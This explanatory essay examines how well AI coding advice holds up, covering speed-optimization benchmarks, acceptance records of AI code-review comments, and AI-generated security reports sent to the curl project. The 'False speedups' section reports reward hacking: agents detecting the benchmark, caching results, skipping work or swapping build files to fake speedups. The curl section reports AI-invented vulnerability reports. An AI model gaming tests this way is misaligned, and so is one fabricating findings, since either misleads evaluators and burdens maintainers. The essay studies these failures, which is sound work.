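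SWE-Perf has a more basic problem in that the expert's changes hardly altered how long its tests took to run. Noisy machines do not explain this, since its timings varied less between replays than those of the other two benchmarks. Unit tests check whether code is correct and usually run quickly, so they may barely use the code that the expert improved. A model that equals the expert on such a task may have achieved nothing, so SWE-Perf scores are weak evidence of whether models can improve code.

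### The best of ten attempts

Chen and colleagues then examined ten public submissions, made with different models, for each of the 450 valid tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks (85.3%). On the other 66, the best submission typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup. At least one submission was correct and faster than the original program on 449 of the 450 tasks.

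A user who asks one model once is less likely to get a successful result than one who can choose the best of many attempts. If ten independent attempts each succeeded on 17% of tasks, together they would cover about 84%. The table of eight models shows that real submissions are individually better than this, and that the tasks they succeed on overlap more. Even the best submission fell short of the expert on nearly half of the SWE-fficiency tasks. On the 66 hardest tasks, 160 of the 660 attempts failed the tests or other validation.

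Advice on making programs faster is still one of the few kinds where a user could collect ten suggestions and choose well among them, because timing the resulting programs is easy. Someone choosing between ten critiques of an essay has no similar measurement. Getting ten suggestions costs about ten times as much as getting one, and the user needs good tests because the fastest program may be broken. Shetty and colleagues found smaller gains from repetition with 2025 models, where ten attempts by the same model raised success on GSO to about 15%.

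### False speedups

Choosing the fastest result also favours any attempt that gamed the measurement. A program can look faster because it reuses an answer stored from an earlier run, detects the test's inputs, or skips part of its job. Researchers call these reward hacks. Ma and colleagues saw agents make a pandas function return its input unchanged, and during development some agents tried to detect whether the benchmark was running their code. Ma and colleagues added checks that reject solutions that try to detect the benchmark or that store results between timing runs.

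Shetty and Jain (November 2025) measured how common this was on GSO. They gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change and the model's change, asked several times whether the model's change was a hack, and took the majority answer. On average, 30% of the attempts were hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. For OpenAI's o3, this second share was as high as 30%. Yet the prompt includes the line "Do not overoptimize for just the specific inputs". *GSO*, a page on the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, reproduces the prompt in full.

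These shares are of attempts, not of the successes counted in a leaderboard score. GSO's threshold excludes many hacks because they fail to reach 95% of the expert's speedup. GSO's leaderboard now has a separate column that deducts the hacks its detector finds, but Stanford AIMS Lab does not mark its 44.1% and 40.2% as adjusted, so the true shares could be lower. The detector is a model judge. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the hacks it reported, which is a good way to find false positives but cannot show how many hacks it missed. Chen and colleagues do not report screening their 384 successes for hacks.

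Two later benchmarks tried to make hacking harder. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked seven combinations of model and agent software to speed up 12 C programs with deliberately inserted slow spots, and checked the results with hidden tests. After the first round, some speedups were still far larger than ordinary optimization could explain. An automated screen, followed by an expert's reading of the logs, confirmed seven shortcuts that the hidden tests had not stopped. Several programs produced the expected answers without doing the work. One replaced a file in the build and appeared to run 110 times as fast.

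Cui and colleagues discarded that result and ran the other six again under stricter instructions. Under these, for example, a lookup function had to return the values stored in it and could not calculate them from the keys. The inflated speedups had reached 492.8, while the six new ones ranged from 1.0 to 13.1. GPT-5.5 took six of the seven shortcuts and Kimi K2.6 took one, but the expert reviewed only suspicious cases, so these counts don't fairly compare how often each model cheats.

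Some specialization is good engineering, since a company that always runs the same kind of job may want a program tuned to that job. Cui and colleagues accept that whether such tuning counts as a shortcut depends on the task. They judge it by whether the speedup would hold on equivalent data that the agent has not seen.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) builds that test into its scoring of 722 kernels, short routines that do the heavy computation in scientific programs and AI models. A separate program generates fresh inputs of varying size and content from a secret starting number. The agent can ask for a provisional score on one set of inputs, but its final grade comes from another set generated from a different secret number, so an answer copied from earlier inputs fails the correctness check. The separate program also does the timing, and it counts a difference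 in speed only if a statistical test supports it. Otherwise, it records the speedup as 1, meaning no change.

That last rule matters even when nobody cheats. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of four earlier benchmarks in which only 6.11% of the solutions labelled as fast were significantly faster than the standard ones when timed again over 30 runs. The agents' results also vary between runs. In 20 identical runs on one text-search kernel, Qwen3.8-27B's results ranged from about half to 100 times the original speed. Cui and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so their results can show that a certain speedup is possible but are weak evidence of which model is better.

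### Knowing where to look and when to stop

In every GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency task, an expert had already found something to improve. The model is told to make the code faster, and it receives a script that runs the slow code or, in SWE-Perf, the names of the functions to optimize. A person who asks for general advice on a program gives no such hints. The program may have no slow spot worth fixing, and a useful adviser would have to recognise that. These benchmarks include no such programs, so they cannot measure how often a model would propose a pointless optimization. In this respect they resemble the bug-fixing tests that supply a failing input.

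Even when they had the script, models often worked on the wrong part of the code. Ma and colleagues divided each expert's speedup among the functions the expert had edited, and found that over 68% of it came from functions the model didn't edit. Editing a different function isn't always worse, since a model may reach the same speed another way. But in the pandas example above, and in others like it, the model sped up a special case and left the main source of slowness unchanged.

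Models often fail even when they are told where and how to make an improvement. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini written plans based on the expert's change, including which files to edit, and it still succeeded on only 5.7% of tasks in one attempt. It did much better in Python than in the lower-level languages where much of the speed comes from. Without a plan but with ten attempts, it solved 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4.0% of the others. The newer models in Chen and colleagues' audit seem to have a similar but milder weakness. On 32 of the 66 tasks where every submission did worse than the expert's, the best submission used the same general type of optimization as the expert but gained less from it.

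Models may also give up too early. Where they trailed the expert on SWE-fficiency, they typically stopped after 30 to 50 actions, though they were allowed 100. Cui and colleagues had agents write a summary of what they had tried, then started a new session from the changed program and the summary. The second session made the program faster in all eight trials, by 2% to 148%. The trials covered only two tasks and gave the agents extra computing time, so a longer first session might have done as well. MiniMax describes a more extreme case, in which M3 spent about 24 hours on a routine for graphics processors and found its best version on the 145th of 147 submissions.

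Further rounds of work seem to help more here than in the experiments where models reviewed their own answers, probably because the agent can time each version and return to an earlier one if the new one is slower.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small test of a separate skill, choosing what to measure. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash each expert's change and asked it to write a script that would reveal the speedup. In 47% of cases, the script showed no significant speedup. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, and stronger ones may do better. Still, a model that can't measure the effect of a change it has been shown is unlikely to find a slow spot that nobody has pointed out.

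### Improvements a clock cannot score

A faster program can be harder to maintain, which timing does not measure. In one pandas task, the expert replaced a slow loop with a simpler call and made the code 1.38 times as fast. GPT-5 mini made it 1.98 times as fast, for a speedup ratio of 1.43, by adding a special path that depends on how the data are stored. SWE-fficiency counts this as a clear win over the expert, but Ma and colleagues also use the edit as an example of code that is harder to maintain. They found that models often altered a library's behaviour globally or kept results in shared storage, while experts made small, contained changes. This finding is based on the researchers' reading of the edits rather than a count.

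The problem is greater for refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. A good refactoring may not make the program faster. Its benefit appears months later, if people find the code easier to understand and change. Passing tests show only that it did no immediate harm. Good results on speed benchmarks are therefore no reason to trust a model's advice on structure, and developers adopt some AI suggestions that make their code more complex.

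## Records of AI review comments in software projects

Benchmarks can measure whether a model's advice is right, and researchers can use the records of real projects to see what people did with it. On GitHub, an AI reviewer attaches each comment to particular lines of a pull request, often with replacement code. The pull request's author may apply that code directly, fix the problem another way, reply, mark the discussion as resolved, or do nothing. GitHub stores these responses, so researchers can count them for hundreds of thousands of comments.

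### Suggested code that entered the project

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. AI agents started 155,397 of them and people started the rest. The agents proposed replacement code 88,011 times and the people 25,673 times. A suggestion counted as adopted only if it met four conditions:

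1. A later commit in the same pull request changed the exact line to which the suggestion was attached.
2. The new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original code.
3. No later commit reversed the change.
4. The project merged the pull request.

By this standard, projects adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of the people's. The agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so the number adopted from each group was almost the same, about 14,600 and 14,500.

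The quality of the advice may explain only part of the gap. Agents wrote replacement code in more than half of their conversations, while people did so in about a fifth, presumably when they were fairly sure of it. Human reviewers can also often withhold approval until the author makes the change. Some of the text posted from human accounts may have come from AI tools, but there is no way to tell from the records.

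The researchers examined 383 agent suggestions that had received a reply but were not adopted, to find out why. In 28.7% of cases, the suggested code was wrong or would have broken something. In 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, and in 16.4%, the change was unnecessary or already in place. In another 11.2%, the reply said that the problem was fixed, but no matching commit existed. In most of the remaining cases, the developer preferred another style or postponed the work.

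Zhong and colleagues also applied 8,985 of the adopted suggestions one at a time and compared 111 measures of the code before and after. The changes in nine measures differed significantly between agents' and people's suggestions. Agents' suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for people's. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, rose by 0.044 per file with an agent's suggestion and fell by 0.063 with a person's.

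These differences are small. Agents' suggestions added about one line of code for every four adopted, and one path through the code for every 23. An added path may well be worthwhile if it checks for a missing value. Results also varied by tool, with adopted suggestions from Greptile reducing complexity by almost one path on average. The result is a reason to examine how adopted suggestions change the code, but it is weak evidence that agents' suggestions make code worse.

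### Discussions marked as resolved

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, July 2026) reported a much higher figure. It examined 54,713 comments that GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex had made in 341 popular Python projects, and counted a comment as useful if a person marked its discussion as resolved or replied that the problem was fixed. Of the 53,086 comments left after excluding those that only AI agents had resolved, 37,512 (71%) were useful.

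Developers resolved 33,265 of Copilot's 45,668 comments (about 73%), compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The abstract mislabels Copilot's rate, which it gives as 72.9%, as its share of all resolved comments. That share was about 85%, mainly because Copilot wrote most of the comments.

These rates are a poor guide to which tool is most accurate, because the tools comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which more often dealt with documentation or alternative approaches. Across all three tools, developers found 67% of comments on functional problems useful, compared with 74% of comments on structure, clarity and documentation. Suggestions for better wording in documentation are probably easier to accept than claims that a program is broken.

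The age of the comments is also uncertain. The paper describes collecting data in early 2026 on pull requests created up to December 2023, but its sample includes only projects with pull requests from after December 2024. The 2023 date is probably a mistake, since few pull requests from that year would still have been open when these tools began reviewing. Most of the comments probably date from 2025, before the strongest current models were released.

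Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved and replied to only 1,056 of those. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions and sorted the replies into ten groups:

| What the reply shows | Discussions |
|---|---|
| The developer accepted the advice but never marked it as resolved | 114 |
| The existing code was a deliberate design choice | 112 |
| The suggestion was wrong | 67 |
| The developer disagreed with the claim or questioned it | 39 |
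| The matter needed more discussion | 36 |
| The developer passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| The developer postponed the change | 25 |
| The developer accepted a known trade-off | 19 |
| The agent had overlooked an existing fix | 12 |
| The developer dismissed the comment as worthless | 11 |

Four discussions did not fit any group. The paper's title comes from the last group, where one developer replied, "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk".

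In the largest group, developers took the advice, so an unresolved comment was not necessarily rejected. The most common objections were that the code reflected a deliberate design choice and that the suggestion was wrong. Core developers, the most active fifth in each project, wrote 72% of the replies about design choices but 48% of those about wrong suggestions. Recognising a deliberate choice seems to require more knowledge of the project, so a newcomer might accept some suggestions that a core developer would reject.

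The researchers also looked for features that predict whether a comment will be useful in their sense. Replacement code was the strongest predictor. Of the comments that included it, 75.5% were useful, compared with 64.6% of the others. Long comments were slightly less likely to be useful, and comments that cited a rule, an example or a benefit were slightly more likely. Together, the features predicted little. Given one useful comment and one that was not, the statistical model would identify the useful one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Replacement code may help mainly because it saves work, rather than because the advice is more accurate.

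### Why 16.6% and 71% are both possible

The two studies would often count the same event differently. In the examples below, the agent proposed replacement code and the project later merged the pull request.

| What the developer does | Adopted? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the code and marks the discussion as resolved | Yes | Yes |
| Applies the code and leaves the discussion open without replying | Yes | No |
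| Fixes the problem differently and marks the discussion as resolved | Usually no | Yes |
| Decides that the suggestion is wrong and marks the discussion as resolved | No | Yes |
| Applies code that is wrong and marks the discussion as resolved | Yes | Yes |

The 16.6% is for suggestions with replacement code, while the 71% is for all comments, including those that only describe a problem. The 16.6% covers 16 review bots in projects where AI agents had reviewed at least 100 pull requests. The 71% covers three tools in Python projects, and Copilot wrote more than 80% of the comments.

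Even within one dataset, the gap between human and AI reviewers depends on how adoption is defined. Zhong and colleagues also counted conversations in which a later change addressed the comment in any way and survived in the merged code. When an agent reviewed code written by a person, 24.5% of conversations led to such a change without further discussion, compared with 47.6% when a person reviewed it. By this looser standard, people's comments were about twice as likely as agents' to lead to a change, whereas their suggested code was more than three times as likely to be adopted.

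Other published rates vary just as widely. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a deployment at the company Beko where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate near 40% for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against written best practices.

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit. Of the 31,073 comments that developers replied to, they accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. More than 90% of all the comments received no reply, so the overall acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3%, if developers ignored all of these, to 94%, if they silently accepted them all.

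### Accepted advice that is wrong

Neither adoption nor resolution measures precision, because people sometimes accept bad advice. An engineer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) described AI comments that look plausible but make no sense, which lead people to change the code and introduce problems. Such a change could appear in the records as both an adopted suggestion and a resolved comment.

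Developers also leave good suggestions unused, so the adoption rate may be well below the share that are sound. If the 383 answered suggestions in Zhong's sample were typical of all those that projects did not adopt, and the adopted ones were sound, then roughly 24% of all agent suggestions would have been incorrect, another 14% unnecessary, and the remaining 62% at least reasonable. That is almost four times the adoption rate. The first assumption is shaky, because developers may be more likely to reply to a wrong suggestion than to one they merely postpone.

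A developer who takes a correct review comment seriously may still edit the code and close the discussion without fully repairing the fault. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the developer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still lets zero through. If the developer then marks the discussion as resolved, the record looks the same as it would after a complete repair. A later version rejects zero as well, but then a change to a helper function lets it through again, and nothing in the old discussion changes.

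### Anthropic's figures and the silence of engineers

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a review tool that the company already used on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, and the system then checks the findings and ranks them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before it used the tool to 54% afterwards.

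This shows that more changes now get comments, as one would expect from a reviewer that looks at almost everything, but not how many more faults Anthropic fixed. The announcement does not define "substantive", and the pull requests may have changed too, because code output per engineer had tripled in a year. Larger pull requests alone could raise the overall share, since the tool reported something on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50.

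Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The announcement does not explain how they marked them, but the documentation for the public tool, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describes a likely method. Each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers are asked to click thumbs-down if the finding was "wrong or noisy". Rating is optional, so if the 1% is a share of all findings, unrated findings are counted as not incorrect.

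In data from the software company Atlassian, reported in *HalluJudge* (2026), developers gave a thumbs-up to 370 of the 557 AI review comments they rated, so about a third of the ratings were negative. The same paper cites earlier work in which only about 5% of comments received explicit feedback. At those rates, developers would mark only about 1.7% of all comments as bad. A tool with fewer than 1% of its comments marked bad could therefore be excellent, or it could have a fair number of false alarms among its rated comments.

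An engineer who doesn't respond to a comment may have agreed and fixed the problem, or may have skimmed the comment, disagreed without bothering to click, or postponed the matter. Still, if most findings had been nonsense, Anthropic's engineers would probably have marked more than 1% of them. Silence followed by a relevant code change is better evidence that the comment was useful. Anthropic's dashboard counts comments that the tool closed because a developer had addressed the issue, but the announcement doesn't include the rate.

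OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers at the company changed their code after 52.7% of its AI reviewer's comments. It also reports that more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The two figures may cover different users, since outside projects also use the tool, but they again show how much a rate depends on the response counted.

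Both companies also describe serious faults that their tools caught. At Anthropic, the tool caught a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a production service, and the change's author said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. These cases show that the tools can prevent real damage, but not how often they do.

### Good ratings and growing workloads

Newman's interviews were part of a larger study of developers at a big software company, evidently Microsoft, where all four researchers worked at the time. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the respondents who rated AI's effects on their reviewing, 78% said quality had improved and 4% said it had got worse, while 68% said they had become faster and 11% said they had become slower.

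Newman and colleagues tried four measures of how much respondents used AI review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Personal use was associated with slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Overall, 56% of respondents found it harder to keep up than before AI-assisted programming, and 22% found it easier.

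This does not show that AI review makes people slower, because people with too many pull requests have more reason to try it. One interviewee built a review agent because reviews threatened to fill the whole working day. The survey also assigned most respondents at random to one of two sets of questions, so the people who rated AI's effect on their reviews were not the ones who reported whether they could keep up. The study therefore cannot show whether the same person liked the tool and gained nothing from it.

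Both answers can be accurate, because total review time is the number of pull requests multiplied by the time each takes. For example, if AI cuts the time per review by 20% but AI-assisted programming produces 50% more pull requests, reviewers spend 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as long as before. The tool still helps in this hypothetical case, because reviewers would spend 1.5 times as long without it.

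Reading and checking AI comments also takes time. In the survey, 89% of those who answered a question about AI comments had checked whether a comment was valid or relevant, and more than a quarter said that AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time. 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. A tool may feel helpful because it explains an unfamiliar change or catches small slips, even if the reviewer still has to look for the serious faults.

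Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a finding as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If catching a real bug saves 60 minutes later, checking the comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another ten, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only six minutes, the chance has to be above 94%. A tool that is nearly always right can therefore waste time on trivial problems, while a less precise one saves time by finding bugs that would take much longer to deal with later. Ratings and resolution rates don't measure the time saved or the time spent checking.

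Few organisations collect the data needed to tell whether AI review reduces defects. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers that CodeRabbit sponsored. Only 22% said that their organisation tracked defects that escaped into production. 38% said that review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI, and 25% said that they had sped up. That question covers all use of AI, including the tools that produce the extra code to be reviewed, so the slowdown cannot be attributed to AI review.

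### Who and what the records leave out

Teams that tried an AI reviewer and gave it up are mostly missing from these records. Lin and colleagues found 6,356 suitable projects in which people had addressed CodeRabbit by name in a pull request, but kept only the 239 with more than 20 such pull requests, to exclude projects that had only experimented with it. Zhong and colleagues required at least 100 pull requests reviewed by AI. These are sensible ways to get enough data, but a team new to such a tool may have a worse experience than the teams that chose to keep it. The records may also understate how useful the tools can be, since a project can leave a bot running on every pull request long after people have stopped reading its comments.

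The surveys also have limitations. About 9% of the people Newman and colleagues contacted gave usable answers, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to reply. Microsoft sells AI programming tools, so its employees may have easier access to them and more encouragement to use them than developers elsewhere.

The companies that make the tools also decide which findings to post. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their reviewer miss more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms. That probably raises the share of comments people act on, but the missed bugs don't appear in records of its comments.

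The records are also older than their publication dates suggest. Zhong's records end in November 2025 and Lin's in September 2025. GitHub does not record which version of an agent wrote a comment. Lin and colleagues found that developers had become more likely to accept CodeRabbit's comments since its release in 2023. The adoption rate of 16.6% is therefore a poor estimate for late-2026 tools, which may do considerably better.

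More records of the same kind would not fix these problems. A better estimate of precision would require a random sample of comments, including those nobody answered, and someone to check each claim against the code. Projects seldom do this for ordinary review comments, though some, including curl, do it for reports of security flaws.

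## One project's record: security reports to curl

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. People who think they have found a security flaw in it send a report to the maintainers, the small group that looks after the code. The maintainers check each claim and then publish the report, even if it was wrong. Stenberg (2026) calls this openness a requirement for any reporting system the project uses. The result is a record of one kind of critique over several years, with verdicts from people who know the code. Most of the figures come from Daniel Stenberg himself, who founded curl and still leads it.

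A bug is a fault that makes a program behave wrongly. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to harm someone, such as by reading private data or running code on another person's computer. One of Stenberg's examples involves cookies, small pieces of data that a website asks a program to store and send back later. curl refuses cookies set for a whole public domain such as co.uk, because it would otherwise send them to unrelated sites. Until June 2026, a server could get past this check by adding a dot after the domain name. The maintainers classed this as a vulnerability because an attacker could exploit it. If the dot had only made curl reject a valid cookie, it would have been an ordinary bug.

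Each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE (a number in a public catalogue of security flaws), a written advisory and a severity of LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. Many users then have to update. Even the maintainers can find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug.

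### Invented reports and the end of the bounty

curl used to pay people who found vulnerabilities, an arrangement called a bug bounty. During 2025 and early 2026, it received more and more reports that AI had made up. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, takes one of them apart. It named a function that does not exist, described a crash that does not happen, and included a debugging session and memory contents that were both fictitious. The report was polite and confident, and someone still had to read it to find out that none of it was real.

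AI tools were already finding real flaws in the same period. In one week of December 2025, curl received six reports. Two were clearly invented and one described a real problem. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. The quality of a report evidently depended heavily on which tool someone used and whether they checked its output.

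The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026 and left HackerOne, the website that handled them. It returned on March 1 without the reward, and the reports changed after that. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invented reports were no longer a problem, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the maintainers were confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities. That share matched or slightly exceeded the 2024 level, before the surge in AI reports. The share describing real bugs that were not vulnerabilities had grown.

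When someone on social media asked what had changed, Stenberg, writing as bagder (2026), replied that curl had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". But curl had ended the bounty only weeks earlier, which could explain why the bad reports disappeared, since people could no longer make money by inventing them. Better tools probably account for most of the increase in good reports, because more of them arrived even though curl no longer paid for them.

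The change has lasted, with few exceptions. In August, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, reported a made-up submission from a researcher badly misled by an AI. By October, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that such reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months. He infers the AI use from the reports' wording, length and detail, since reporters rarely name the tool they used.

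### One vulnerability from Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at finding security flaws that it initially gave access only to selected organisations. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the maintainers the results in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the maintainers agreed with one, which they rated low severity. Another was just a bug, and the other three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions (Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*).

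Those three show that a model can describe a program's behaviour correctly and still raise a false alarm. A function may be dangerous if a programmer ignores a warning in its documentation, but the maintainers do not count that as a flaw in the function.

The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Mythos's bug reports were therefore much more reliable than its reports of security vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, because he saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. He added that it might do better on other code.

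The comparison put Mythos at a disadvantage because other AI tools had already checked curl's code. Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from the security firms AISLE and ZeroPath, along with OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The easier faults were gone by the time Mythos was run on the code. Its results show how much it could add to the earlier tools' work, but not how well it would have done on the code they started with.

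Stenberg considers AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers. They can detect when code contradicts its own comments or breaks the rules of an internet protocol, and they can check code written for computers that the project cannot run itself. By May he had seen them report only familiar types of vulnerability.

### An empty list in August

On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that six of them became CVEs within days, all rated LOW. One concerned connections that curl keeps open for reuse. The project's own vulnerability record confirms that after a program changed which certificates it trusted, curl could still reuse a connection made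 under the old setting. The record credits Fort, who works at AISLE, with finding the flaw.

AISLE says that one of the other reports was a false alarm and the rest described valid minor bugs, which would make 28 of the 29 correct. The maintainers published ten CVEs with the September 2 release, but they had paused their assessments a few days earlier. After the release they still had a long queue of reports, mostly from AISLE, and already knew that it contained more vulnerabilities (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*). It is unclear how many of the queued reports were among the original 29, so six may not be the final count of vulnerabilities in that group.

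Fort calls the result "six to zero", which is accurate for new findings in those few days. But the maintainers had spent months fixing what the other tools reported, so the zero means only that those tools had nothing to add. AISLE had also scanned curl before, and says it had made important improvements to its system in late summer. The episode is good evidence that code can still have flaws when one tool finds none. It is weaker evidence about which system is best in general, although Stenberg confirms that AISLE has found more curl vulnerabilities than any other group or individual, 35 in about a year.

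Three weeks after the empty lists, Anthropic's newer OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws, found a serious vulnerability in curl. If curl uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could end the transfer in a way that left curl using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, at worst, run code on the victim's computer. Running code required an upload of roughly the right size and a particular memory layout, so a crash was more likely. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They rated it HIGH, the first such rating since October 2023.

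The Mythos report from May found no vulnerabilities involving unsafe use of memory, and it listed this part of curl among the areas it covered. Stenberg does not say when the flaw entered the code, but if it was already there in May, Mythos missed it. Stenberg (2026) announced 22 vulnerabilities for the October release, including this one.

### Forty-five findings from OSS Scanner

At the end of October, one of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in regular scans by OSS Scanner. On November 5, an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one of them MEDIUM and the other 44 LOW. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed when Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published their verdicts on November 18:

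- Five were vulnerabilities, all of them LOW.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong. It mistook the safe way of doing something for the unsafe one, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner's precision depends on which problems count as real:

vulnerabilities / findings = 5 / 45 = 11%

real problems / findings = (5 + 36) / 45 = 91%.

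The scanner labelled all 45 of its findings as vulnerabilities, and almost nine in ten of those labels were wrong. But only four of the findings would be useless to a maintainer who wants correct code. If the scanner had labelled all 45 as bugs, 91% of the labels would have been right even though it was no better at finding faults, but nobody would have known which five were urgent.

The choice also reverses the comparison with other reports. The table uses AISLE's own count for August. The last row combines Stenberg's April figure of 15–16% with his average of about 43% for ordinary bugs earlier in 2026.

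| Source | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May (vulnerability claims only) | 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 (21%) | 28 (97%) |
| OSS Scanner, November (vulnerability claims only) | 45 | 5 (11%) | 41 (91%) |
| Reports to curl, earlier in 2026 | – | 15–16% | almost 60% |

OSS Scanner identified vulnerabilities less often than the average report but real problems much more often. A few borderline cases could explain the first difference. By November, curl had raised its requirements for a LOW vulnerability and was classing more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. If the maintainers had judged two more of the 45 to be vulnerabilities, the share would have been 7 / 45, or 16%, the same as in April. The second difference is too large to explain this way.

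Results also vary between scans of the same project. In June, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. A week later, the maintainers were treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

### Faults in accurate reports

Reports that misjudge a problem's severity almost always overstate it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, which announced a change of policy, Stenberg (2026) wrote that researchers basically never understate a problem, and that the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions in recent years below HIGH. Human reporters also struggle to judge severity, so this fault did not begin with AI. OSS Scanner gave modest severity ratings, but it exaggerated by calling bugs vulnerabilities at all.

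Many reports describe problems that users are unlikely to encounter. curl has hundreds of options, and a model can keep trying combinations until something unexpected happens. Some combinations make no sense in practice, and others fail so consistently that a programmer would notice at once. Bugs reported by users, by contrast, have already affected at least one person.

The reports are also too long. They are often repetitive and hundreds of lines long, even when the problem is simple. Stenberg asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves and explain the flaw and its consequences in a few sentences. Someone who cannot do that probably does not understand the report well enough to send it.

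Proposed fixes are less reliable than the diagnoses. A few of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. The finding that reversed safe and unsafe shows why applying such patches automatically is dangerous. AI has been more helpful in producing reproducers, small programs that trigger the fault. These used to be hard for reporters to write, and they let maintainers confirm that a problem is real.

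### The cost of checking correct reports

The maintainers have to check the claim in every report and decide how serious it is. If the claim is right, they also write a fix, find out which versions have the flaw, write an advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter (Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*). According to Stenberg's October slides, this work takes hours to days per issue. The fix is usually quick once the team understands the problem. Better reports take longer to assess than bad ones, so a more accurate reporting tool can create more work for the people who receive its reports.

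By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day on average. On one Thursday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as had arrived in two months two years earlier (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). During one stretch in October, about ten arrived each day. If each took four hours to handle, one person would need a 40-hour week to handle a single day's reports. Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

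His slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, at a cost of about $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and a company could start with the findings rated most severe, but even much shorter reviews would cost far more than the scan.

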